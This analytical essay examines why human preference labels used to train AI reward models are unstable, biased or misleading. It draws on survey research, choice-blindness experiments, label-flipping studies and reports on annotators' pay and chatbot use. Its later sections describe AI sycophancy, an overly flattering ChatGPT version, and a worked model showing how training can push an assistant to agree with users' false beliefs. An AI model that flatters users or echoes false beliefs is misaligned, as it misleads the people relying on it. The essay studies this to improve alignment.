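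People who used the same word did not always want the same thing. Some who asked for truth wanted expert consensus, while others wanted all sides of a question, or unpopular facts. A slider labelled "factual" would not reveal these differences, and a reward model that gives each answer one score would struggle to satisfy all of these people.

People disagreed about other wishes. Among the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% were in favour, 33% were against, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 11% who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% wanted them and 23% objected to them. Many people also attached conditions, such as that an assistant should never sound human unless a user asks it to. People cannot express such a condition by picking between two answers, although many picks in different situations might reveal it.

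These figures are rough. Two people who independently sorted the same sample of replies agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.49. The replies averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe them as "top of mind", so someone who did not mention truthfulness may have taken it for granted.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also read 50 of the conversations and checked the facts. They found 12 answers that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases the participant had chosen the answer with the most mistakes. They suggest that users may make models less truthful this way without knowing it. Two cases are too few to show how often that happens. They also don't show that the participants cared less about truth than people say they do, because someone who wants an accurate answer can still choose a wrong one if they don't notice the error.

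## Whether there is a settled preference to report

An annotator who tries to give an honest opinion may not have one. Someone who has never thought about how an assistant should advise a novelist still has to pick an answer, and might pick the other one tomorrow. Political scientists and psychologists have spent decades studying why people change their answers, and they disagree about whether the people or the questions are at fault.

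### The same question twice

Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, measured how often people change their answers when nothing else has changed. Most of their questions asked people to choose between two options, such as candidates, each with a list of attributes. After a few similar questions, the same choice appeared again. Across 53 online surveys, an average of 23.0% of people gave a different answer the second time. People do not seem to notice the repetition. When other researchers used the same method, none of their 9,472 respondents mentioned it.

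If everyone guessed at random, 50% would change their answers, so 23% is nearly half the rate for pure guessing. But the same figure could arise if 46% of people guessed and the rest never changed their answers, or if everyone had a settled preference and answered against it about 13% of the time, so it does not show how many people were guessing.

These questions closely resemble the comparisons annotators make. Annotators probably change their picks less often when one answer is plainly better, and perhaps more often when the answers differ mainly in tone or in the values they express.

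### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that many survey answers are "non-attitudes", which people give without holding any opinion on the question. Researchers had interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in consecutive interviews, when 10 in 20 would have done so by chance. If people without an opinion answered at random, about 30% of people had a firm opinion.

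Converse also argued that if people were gradually changing their minds, their answers in the second interview should have predicted those in the third better than their answers in the first did. But the first and second sets of answers predicted the third equally well. He concluded that the public was split between people who never changed their answers and people who answered at random each time. This model fitted a question about the roles of government and private business in housing and electricity almost perfectly, and other questions less well.

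Researchers in Cincinnati later asked people whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act should be repealed. There was no such law, but about a third of respondents took a side. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion on it.

Annotators are under similar pressure when the task requires them to pick an answer. If they guess, their labels are not evidence of anyone's values. But people who have never considered a question do not always guess. Someone who distrusts the government might want to repeal any law with a name like "Public Affairs Act". Even though no such act exists, their answer would be some evidence of their distrust.

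### Preferences built while answering

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people's preferences can reverse when the form of the question changes. Suppose bet A offers a 90% chance of winning $10, and bet B offers a 10% chance of winning $90. Each pays $9 on average. Many people who choose the safer bet in a pair like this demand more money to sell the riskier one. Someone might choose A over B but then ask $8 for A and $15 for B, which ranks B higher.

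Lichtenstein and Slovic thought the reversals occurred because each question draws attention to a different feature of the bets. A price is an amount of money, so people asked to name one start from the prize and adjust too little for the odds. When they choose between bets, they give the odds more weight. The reversals persisted in 1979 when the economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate them by using real money.

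Slovic concluded in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. If this also happens with AI answers, an annotator could pick a frank answer over a reassuring one and still give the reassuring one a higher score out of 100. A researcher who had only the scores and another who had only the picks would draw opposite conclusions about the same person.

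A constructed preference can still be evidence about a value. An annotator who has no view on how to advise novelists may form a preference between two answers by applying a long-held belief that friends should be honest with each other. But another wording or another pair of answers might have brought a different value to mind.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that developers can reasonably train on some constructed preferences. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, that is a weak preference with a measurable strength. They object to training on picks that vary with something the assistant should not learn from, such as which answer appeared first, or that reflect no preference at all.

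### Two sides of the same person

In 1987, researchers for the American National Election Studies tested what people have in mind when they answer policy questions. They interviewed 457 people by telephone and interviewed 360 of them again about a month later. Half the sample described their thoughts before answering each question, and the other half explained their thinking immediately afterwards.

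Zaller and Feldman (1987), in *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, report that almost everyone who had to stop and think made at least one relevant comment, and that the average was about four per issue. This counts against the idea that most people have nothing in mind. But about 40% made comments on both sides of an issue within one interview, and about two-thirds did so across the two interviews.

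Zaller and Feldman illustrate this with a man whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about a guaranteed income. He thought most rich people did not deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. Although he had strong views about what was fair, he could not decide whether the government should guarantee incomes.

*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) distinguishes answering questions from revealing preferences. It assumes that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whatever ideas are at the top of their heads. Suppose an annotator compares two answers to a novelist, one frank and one reassuring, and has ten thoughts about how to advise them, seven that favour frankness and three that favour reassurance. If one thought comes to mind at random each time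 and determines the choice, the annotator will choose the frank answer 70% of the time. Shown the same pair twice, the annotator will contradict themselves 42% of the time, even though they have a reason for each choice.

On this account, an annotator who changes their pick may value both frankness and kindness. One label would be weak evidence of how that person balances the two, and many labels would be stronger. Many labels would still mislead if something kept reminding the annotator of the same consideration. For example, an annotator who had just judged ten answers for rudeness might keep thinking about manners.

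Jenke and King tried to test this by asking people the same question immediately before each of the two identical choices. If that question determined which ideas came to mind, people's choices should have become more stable, but they did not.

### The case for stable attitudes

Other political scientists drew the opposite conclusion from Converse's evidence. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) attributed nearly all the inconsistency to vague questions rather than to the people answering them. If a question can mean several things, someone with a fixed opinion may answer it differently each time.

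The argument depends on how measurement error affects correlations. In a simple model, the correlation between two sets of answers is the correlation between people's true attitudes multiplied by the reliability of the question. If the reliability is 0.5 and true attitudes two years apart correlate at 0.8, answers two years apart will correlate at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. Over four years, the same rate of drift lowers the correlation between true attitudes to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and the correlation between answers to 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.32.

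Converse found that the correlation between answers did not fall over the longer period, which in this model means that true attitudes did not drift. If answers correlate at 0.40 over both periods, true attitudes correlate at 1 and the reliability of the answers is 0.40. The pattern that led Converse to infer random answers therefore fits equally well with perfectly stable attitudes and a poor question.

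Converse had anticipated the complaint about poor questions. People who raised an issue themselves elsewhere in the interview gave much more stable answers to the standard questions about it, so the wording was clear enough for those who cared. Zaller and Feldman also pointed out that measurement error would have to account for two-thirds or more of the variation in typical answers, and that proponents of this explanation had said little about what the error was.

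If people have stable attitudes and each question measures them poorly, averaging the answers to many questions should measure them better. Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder did this in 2008 and found stable opinions on broad areas of policy. If one question has a reliability of 0.40 and the errors are independent, the average of ten equally good questions about the same attitude has a reliability of (10 × 0.40)/(1 + 9 × 0.40), or 0.87.

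This finding is encouraging for anyone who wants to infer values from labels. A person can have a stable general outlook without a settled view on each question, and a value such as frankness is more like a general outlook than a preference between two particular answers. But the averaging has to combine many picks by the same person, whereas a reward model usually combines picks by different people. Combining different people's picks shows which answers are popular, but not whether any one annotator consistently favours frankness.

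Jenke and King doubt both explanations. They find it implausible that people lack preferences on major issues, partly because thousands of studies have found systematic patterns in survey answers. They also rewrote four questions from the 2008 American National Election Study to remove known faults, such as asking two things at once. Two of the new versions produced slightly more instability and two slightly less, but no difference was statistically significant. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that people with real preferences still vary in how they answer.

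The dispute matters for how we interpret labels. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators who valued frankness picked the frank answer, and 30% of the others did. Suppose that these are their settled preferences and that 23% of annotators would change their pick if they saw the pair again. The table shows how strongly a frank pick would support the claim that an annotator values frankness, depending on why people change their picks.

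| Why 23% change their pick | Likelihood ratio from one pick | Likelihood ratio from the majority of three picks |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes against a settled preference 13% of the time | 2.04 | 2.42 |
| 46% of annotators have no preference and flip coins | 1.69 | 1.69 |

Repeating the question helps if annotators have preferences but sometimes make mistakes. If some of them have no preference and choose at random, the majority of three such answers is as random as a single one.

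Plott, who had failed to make the preference reversals disappear, later suggested that people discover their preferences through practice. A newcomer to a market may act on impulse at first, then behave more consistently after seeing the results of several decisions. Professional annotators get plenty of practice, but they rarely learn how the advice they picked turned out, so the practice may mostly teach them which choices pass quality checks.

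### Inconsistent ratings of AI answers and requests

Ghafouri and colleagues extended this debate to preference labels by looking in PRISM and PluriHarms for cases in which the same person had rated two very similar items. They counted two ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs were inconsistent (19.9%), and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 were (35.7%).

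These figures overstate how often people contradicted themselves. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical answers. In the other 71, the answers differed, so people may have had good reason to score them differently. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs of ratings concerned requests that Ghafouri and colleagues expected people to rate differently. One such pair was a question about how a school records grades and another about which personal details it keeps. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" ratings differed in the expected direction.

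Ghafouri and colleagues also report that the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs. Their appendix gives a similar overall rate, 54.9%, for a much larger pool of 43,933 pairs. PRISM has 8,011 conversations, and four answers to the opening message of each would make six pairs per conversation, or about 48,000 in total. The larger pool may therefore consist mostly of different answers to the same message, which annotators were supposed to tell apart.

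The clearest evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which a person gave the same answer, from the same model to the same message, scores at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong.

| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A standard reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
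| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a statement about people who lead insurrections scored 63 and 85 |

Ghafouri and colleagues chose these cases because they were inconsistent, so the cases do not show how common inconsistency is. The researchers also had to judge whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about each answer. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. They took the close match between content and classification as support for their categories, but the match partly follows from how they defined those categories.

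The greetings have another possible explanation. PRISM participants saw up to four answers to their opening message at once, so someone might rate a polite reply highly beside a rude one and poorly beside a warmer one. That person would have a preference, but the score would depend on the other replies shown.

Only 4 of the 44 cases involved ethical or political values, and Ghafouri and colleagues classified none of those as non-attitudes. Misjudging a preference such as how much people like being greeted does not put anyone's values at risk. The cases therefore provide little support for the paper's wider claim that the problem is common in the judgments that matter most for alignment.

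PluriHarms offers better evidence about serious subjects. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests they considered equivalent, which gave 281 pairs of ratings. In 16.7% of these, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate was 5.0% for the pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, 22.2% for the pair about finding weaknesses in software, and 24.2% for the pair about a nuclear reactor. One person rated one reactor request 100 and the other 0.

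One researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and readers could disagree. One of the software requests ruled out exploiting the weaknesses, while the other asked for "detailed steps". One reactor request mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output, which a layperson might take for a legitimate aim. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that seven pairs of requests, including the four they expected to differ, are too few to generalise from. When they surveyed 15 people about similar rewordings, two (about 13%) gave inconsistent ratings.

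The average ratings for the software requests were almost the same, 48.2 and 49.3, so individual differences largely cancelled out. The averages for the reactor requests were 15 points apart. Collecting more ratings would average out the individual differences, but the effect of the reactor wording would remain and would only be measured more precisely.

### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

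Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict on what is harmful. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation expected if that annotator's ratings were grouped at random. A ratio near 1 means the themes made no difference to how the person rated. Most annotators scored below 1, which suggests that their ratings had some structure.

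The half of annotators with the lowest ratios rated requests 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. The correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistent annotators are systematically more permissive, and that including them therefore makes the overall verdict more permissive.

The measure of inconsistency could produce this result by itself. People who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to vary, and dividing by each person's overall variation only partly corrects for this. Suppose that, out of 150 requests, a strict annotator gives 100 to the 120 with any hint of danger, a lenient annotator gives 100 only to the 30 worst, and both give 0 to the rest. Both sets of ratings have an overall variance of 1,600.

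Suppose a theme has ten somewhat dangerous requests, three of them among the worst. The strict annotator gives 100 to all ten, so the variance and the ratio are both 0. The lenient annotator gives 100 to the three worst and 0 to the other seven, for a variance of 2,100 and a ratio of about 1.3. Both have followed their own rule perfectly, but the lenient one looks erratic because the measure counts distinguishing mild cases from severe ones as inconsistency.

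Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Their appendix describes simulations in which five annotators judged each request. Compared with using all annotators, using only the more consistent half flipped 17 of 150 verdicts, and using only the less consistent half flipped 11. The 18.6% figure probably adds these together, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing only the inconsistent annotators flipped about 11%.

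Some verdicts would also flip if a researcher removed half the annotators at random, especially since PluriHarms favours borderline requests. Ghafouri and colleagues give no figure for this. They say nobody yet knows whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

One of the objections they answer is that a more sophisticated statistical model could treat the inconsistency as noise. They reply that the categories need different remedies, since a developer should discard non-attitudes but keep genuine disagreements. This is right in principle, but they concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same ratings, so a developer may not know which remedy to use.

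Another objection is that errors average out in large datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that systematic errors do not, and the reactor requests are a good example. They answer critics who blame inattention by pointing out that inconsistencies remain among people who pass attention checks. They agree that human labels may become less important, but note that developers still use them for safety training, personalisation and evaluation. They also accept that it is not yet known how common these problems are or how much they affect trained models.

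### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also fail to notice when someone switches the option they chose. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers ask people which of two faces they find more attractive, then secretly hand them the other photograph and ask why they chose it. In the original study, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. Many gave detailed reasons for a choice they had not made.

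Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to preference labels. Fifty people on Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some comparisons, a new page showed one answer, labeled as the participant's choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 participants, 39 missed all four of their swaps. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer that wrongly called Lucifer itself a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

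The experiment tests whether people remember and check what they chose, not whether they would choose it again, so it does not show that the original choices were arbitrary. An annotator could prefer the clearer of two answers for a good reason, forget its wording a minute later, and then find something to praise in the other.

The justifications suggest that many participants did have reasons for their choices. Wu used language models to judge which of the two answers each justification matched. In 34.5% of swaps, participants did not report the swap but gave reasons that matched their original answer. In another 21%, they also did not report it, but their reasons matched the swapped answer. In a further 35.5%, they did not report it and their reasons were too vague to match either.

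The design also made the swaps hard to notice. Participants could no longer see both answers, and some pairs may have been quite similar, because Wu excluded only pairs with nearly identical texts. Some participants may have noticed and said nothing. Overall, 40% showed some awareness of the manipulation, including nine who described it afterwards without having objected to any swap.

Other choice-blindness experiments provide better evidence that preferences are constructed. In one study Wu cites, people's later choices shifted towards the faces they falsely believed they had chosen. In another, reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. If believing that we chose something makes us like it more, our preferences cannot have been entirely settled beforehand.

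Wu's results also weaken written explanations as evidence. An explanation helps show why an annotator picked an answer only if the annotator would have explained the other pick differently. A remark like "good response" fits either answer, and the annotator may have come up with even a specific reason after choosing.

### What reversed labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by training two models of different sizes on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing between 10% and 50% of the labels. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were reversed for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. The models' accuracy at predicting the original labels fell much more slowly. With 10% of labels reversed, the smaller model's accuracy dropped by only 0.9 percentage points.

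Under the Bradley–Terry formula, if one answer scores 2 points higher than another, annotators should pick it 88% of the time. Reversing 20% of labels at random lowers this to about 73%, which corresponds to a difference of only 1 point, though the same answer still wins. Random reversals therefore obscure the strength of a preference long before its direction.

Accuracy can still falsely reassure developers. Wu had each reward model choose the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt, then scored its choices with a model trained on the original labels. The reward model trained with half the labels reversed chose answers that were no better than random ones, but the scores it gave them kept rising as it had more answers to choose from.

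Wu nearly destroyed the signal by reversing 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest score gaps, but reversing the same number of labels on clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. Wu considers this worrying because people are probably least certain about close pairs. But an annotator with no preference between the answers in those pairs would guess, and so would reverse only about half of the labels, whereas Wu reversed all of them.

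The 91% figure does not measure how many labels in a real dataset are wrong, because Wu's software swapped the answers after participants had chosen, which annotation companies do not do. To find out how many choices annotators would reverse, a researcher would have to show them the same pairs again, as Jenke and King did with their survey questions.

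## How pay, haste and surface features shape labels

An annotator with a clear preference still has to read both answers to find out which one satisfies it. Someone who values frank criticism but stops after the first paragraph may miss the criticism in the second. Reading carefully takes longer, which lowers the hourly earnings of an annotator paid a fixed sum per comparison.

### Answers that are good enough

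In 1991 the political psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the economist Herbert Simon's term "satisficing" to survey answers that are just good enough. To answer well, a respondent has to work out what a question means, search their memory, combine what they find into a judgment, and match that judgment to one of the options. Krosnick called it weak satisficing when a respondent does all four steps a little carelessly, and strong satisficing when they skip the memory search and the judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable.

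Krosnick expected respondents to satisfice more when a question is difficult, and less when they have the ability and motivation to answer it. All three factors can encourage satisficing in annotation, since the answers may be long, the subject unfamiliar and the result of no consequence to the annotator.

The theory predicts that annotators may take shortcuts, such as choosing the first acceptable answer, giving everything the same score, saying that there is no difference, or choosing at random. Those who make some effort may rely on a cue that is easier to judge than quality, such as length or a confident tone. When many annotators rely on the same cue, their errors are systematic, unlike those from random choices.

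### Time spent and words read

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, timed 4,200 judgments of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Judgments of harmlessness took 56 seconds on average (median 48), and judgments of helpfulness took 57 (median 47). The 32 annotators were in-house professionals, not anonymous crowdworkers.

In another sample from HH-RLHF, a prompt and two answers together averaged 356 words, which an adult reading at an ordinary 240 words a minute would need 89 seconds to read in full. If the conversations in He and colleagues' study were about as long, their annotators must have skimmed. However, the researchers removed idle pauses longer than 30 seconds, and some of those pauses could have been time spent reading a long answer without touching the mouse.

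Harder material takes annotators much longer to compare. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators compared long answers to deliberately difficult questions about documents such as news articles and research papers. Just choosing an answer took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes. When annotators also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and gave reasons, the time rose by only 9%, to 455 seconds. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the choice already required careful reading and thought.

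The best evidence about what annotators read comes from de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*. They blurred the text of 1,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, so 300 Prolific workers had to move the mouse over the words to read them. Three workers judged each comparison.

Some of the results fit the theory. Annotators skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected (about 22 words on average) than in the one they chose (16), which suggests that they often decided partway through. In other respects they were more careful than a strong satisficer would be. They reread text in 54% of trials, most often in the answer they eventually chose, and showed no bias towards the first answer.

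De Langis and colleagues found that annotators who disagreed with each other had read about the same share of the words as those who agreed. They take this as a sign that skimming does not necessarily harm quality. But two annotators can agree even though both skipped the last paragraph of a response and missed dangerous advice in it.

Attention does not guarantee a sensible choice either. One annotator compared two answers to a request for interesting beef patty flavourings. One answer suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, and the other strayed off topic to discuss using mayonnaise as a weapon. The annotator chose the mayonnaise answer after spending a relatively long time on its strangest phrase.

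The experiment may overstate how carefully people normally read, because the instructions told participants to read both answers carefully and the blur made skimming hard. The lack of a first-position bias is also a weak test of the theory, because a second answer is much easier to reach than the tenth item in a list.

### What a quick label means

A fast pick may come from someone who isn't trying, or from someone who finds the choice obvious. Psychologists have found that people often choose faster when their preference is stronger. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tried to use this to train better reward models. Their method compares response times only within groups of similar labels, such as those from the same annotator, because some people are generally slower than others.

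Using response time to gauge preference strength worked on simulated data but not on MultiPref, a real dataset with labels from 227 crowdworkers. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was more useful, and using it raised the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the extra questions MultiPref annotators had to answer, including written justifications, may have obscured any link between response time and preference strength.

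A company that discards its fastest labels therefore risks losing some of the clearest preferences along with the careless ones. Slow reading is also ambiguous, since it could reflect a hard comparison as easily as extra care. In the mouse-tracking study, annotators who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed.

None of these studies randomly assigned annotators different time limits. Doing so would test the effect of haste more directly, because the comparisons and the annotators would otherwise be alike.

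### Timers and pay

AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a union and an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. Only 30% said they were paid for this waiting. Some employers assign an estimated time to each task, and more than half of the workers who had such estimates said the time allowed was often too short to do the work accurately. 87% of respondents regularly received tasks they had not been adequately trained to do.

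The union has an interest in publicising bad conditions, and workers with complaints may have been more willing to take part. The survey also covers data work in general, including rating search results.

Workers describe similar pressures. In *digital boss* (2026), Brad Salomons recounts rating AI output and matching images for an online platform. The software calculated performance from the time spent on each task, and gave the task to someone else if a worker ran over. In The Spinoff's *I spent 18 months training generative AI* (2025), an anonymous worker describes losing all pay for a task if the timer ran out before they submitted it. Later projects paid $25 an hour for a set number of minutes and about $14 after that. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews, also reports lower pay for overtime.

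Piece rates reward speed even without a timer. De Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, which is at most 30 cents per comparison. If we ignore the tutorial, someone who spent a minute on each comparison would earn $18 an hour, and someone who spent half a minute would earn $36.

These accounts show that some annotators have strong reasons to hurry, but they don't show how often hurrying changes which answer an annotator picks. The tightest time limits in the Spinoff account applied to the task of writing prompts and model answers, which takes longer than choosing between two answers. Pay also varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising that rate for civil rights attorneys.

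Some ratings may not be used for training. Google told the Guardian that its contractors' ratings help measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models", according to a statement reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*.

Bad conditions might also change what annotators like. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that annotators under prolonged stress may come to reward different answers, perhaps ones that offer intense emotional validation. If many annotators work under the same strain, their labels could shift together, and checks based on agreement between annotators would not reveal the shift. The hypothesis is untested, though they set out predictions and a plan for testing them. They also acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from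 safety labelling and content moderation.

### Guessing what the reviewer wants

In the Spinoff account, reviewers also scored each of the worker's tasks, and the company threatened to remove people whose scores fell too low. Companies can also check annotators' labels against reference answers chosen in advance, much as OpenAI compared job candidates' rankings with its researchers' own for InstructGPT.

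Such checks discourage random clicking, but they reward annotators for predicting the checker's opinion. Suppose one annotator prefers a frank answer about a novel and another prefers a reassuring one, but both think there is a 70% chance that the reviewer favours the reassuring answer. If they care mainly about their scores, both will pick that answer, and their labels will show only what they expect of reviewers.

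In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes described the same incentive in a newspaper contest. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average choice. A reader who wanted to win would ignore their own taste and pick the faces they expected others to pick.

When labelers predict a reference answer instead of giving their honest opinion, the harm depends on the question. If the reference answer records which of two medicine doses is safe, both approaches will usually lead to the same pick. They can lead to different picks on questions where people reasonably disagree, and those are the questions where a label could have revealed something about people's values.

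### Annotators who use AI

An annotator can save even more effort by asking a chatbot which answer is better. Reports that OpenAI's contractors were using AI originated with the news site 404 Media. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) drew on internal documents and interviews with three anonymous contractors on OpenAI projects. Two said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they said was a termination letter, which raised doubts about the "authenticity" of their work.

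One contractor said that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught using AI, but nobody has published a rate. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, which supplies annotators to AI developers. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using AI for tasks, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

Under the internal guidance, reviewers should look for signs such as repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They may not use AI detectors, which the guidance describes as unreliable. Most of these signs appear only in written work, so they can't help reviewers catch a contractor who simply clicks on the response a chatbot chose.

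Suppose that 20% of annotators let the same chatbot choose their answers, and that it always picks the frank one. At the rates assumed earlier, people who value frankness would pick the frank answer 84% of the time, and others would pick it 44% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 2.67 to 1.91, so a frank pick raises a 50% probability that the annotator values frankness to 66% instead of 73%.

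Measuring agreement might not reveal that annotators are using chatbots. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found that language models tended to agree with each other more than human annotators did. Annotators who consult chatbots could therefore look unusually reliable.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told 404 Media that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Sabotage is harder to detect than carelessness because the saboteur has to read the answers to know which is worst. The sabotaged labels mark the answer the annotator thinks is worst as the preferred one. This is one person's account, and the contractor doubted that their choices made much difference among those of hundreds of other raters.

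### Length, confidence and flattery

In 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement from RLHF in the models of that time came from longer answers. A model they trained with a reward for length alone achieved most of the gains of ordinary RLHF, though another AI model judged the answers. In 2024, the researchers who ran Arena, the public site for comparing models, adjusted their rankings for length and formatting, and several models changed places. Length had the largest effect, while headings and lists had smaller ones.

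Tom Hosking and colleagues had models write more or less assertive answers and found that crowdworkers noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive ones. The crowdworkers misjudged the answers, but people who judge an answer by its confidence may still care a great deal about accuracy and have no easy way to check it.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues studied sycophancy, an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They found that annotators who made the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. But the annotators had themselves played the user in the conversations they judged. An answer that repeats a false belief looks correct to someone who holds it, so the annotators may have been trying to reward true answers.

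Companies now instruct annotators to resist some of these cues. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarise what the user wants, and rate and criticise several possible replies. Internal documents show that OpenAI uses these ratings to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human, after an overly flattering version caused a scandal in 2025. One guide describes the desired style as "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

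This may produce a better assistant, but it makes the labels prescriptive, and so weaker evidence of whether the annotators themselves dislike flattery.

### How training amplifies a bias

Even a slight bias in the labels can have a large effect on the assistant. Suppose users state a false belief, and the untrained assistant agrees with them in 40% of its answers and corrects them in the rest. The answers are otherwise equally good, but annotators prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the agreeing answer scores higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

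If β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, training to the best possible balance between score and penalty gives:

odds of agreeing after training = odds of agreeing before × exp(0.41/β)

| Weight of the penalty (β) | Share of answers that agree with the user |
|---|---|
| Before training | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

With a weak penalty, the assistant almost always agrees with the user, even though annotators picked the correction 40% of the time. Inferring people's tastes from the trained assistant would therefore greatly overstate how much annotators liked agreement.

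Shapira, Benadé and Procaccia analysed this mechanism formally in 2026. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's summary, the direction of the drift depends on the covariance between agreement and the learned reward across the starting model's answers. For a small amount of training, the direction depends on whether agreeing answers score higher on average than the others.

A preference for agreement is therefore not enough to make an assistant more sycophantic. Suppose agreement adds 0.4 to an answer's score, but the starting model's agreeing answers are also vaguer, which lowers their score by 0.6. They then score 0.2 lower on average, and training will at first make the assistant agree less often. The same applies to length or a confident tone, so a developer needs to know how a cue correlates with other qualities in the model's answers.

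### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Developers usually ask people to choose between answers because they expect choosing to be easier than scoring. Dsouza and Kovatchev tested this on 720 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. Thirty-three students on a graduate computer science course rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers in each pair or said they had no preference.

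Annotators agreed with each other about equally in both formats, with a kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for choices. The ratings did not cluster in the middle of the scale, as they might have if annotators had given everything a safe score.

The same person's ratings and choices agreed only 60% of the time. Most mismatches were mild, with the annotator favouring one answer in one format and neither in the other. Annotators favoured opposite answers in only 12% of cases. The pairs that caused strong disagreement also differed between formats, with an overlap of only about a quarter.

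Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the two tasks may measure different things. Some of the mismatch could also be ordinary inconsistency, since attentive people often change their answers when they see the same question twice. The students never repeated a task in the same format, so the study cannot separate the two explanations.

In He and colleagues' study, annotators who chose "neutral" more often when judging helpfulness also tended to choose it more often when judging harmlessness, with a correlation of 0.73. Only ten people did both tasks, but the result suggests that "neutral" partly reflects an annotator's habits as well as the answers in front of them.

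### Checks, experts and genuine tastes

Attention checks, such as a question with an obvious answer, can catch people who click without reading. They are less useful against weak satisficing, because someone can pass them and still judge long answers by their first paragraphs. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the later parts of the answers, which would target the skipping they observed. An annotator using a chatbot could probably pass either kind of check.

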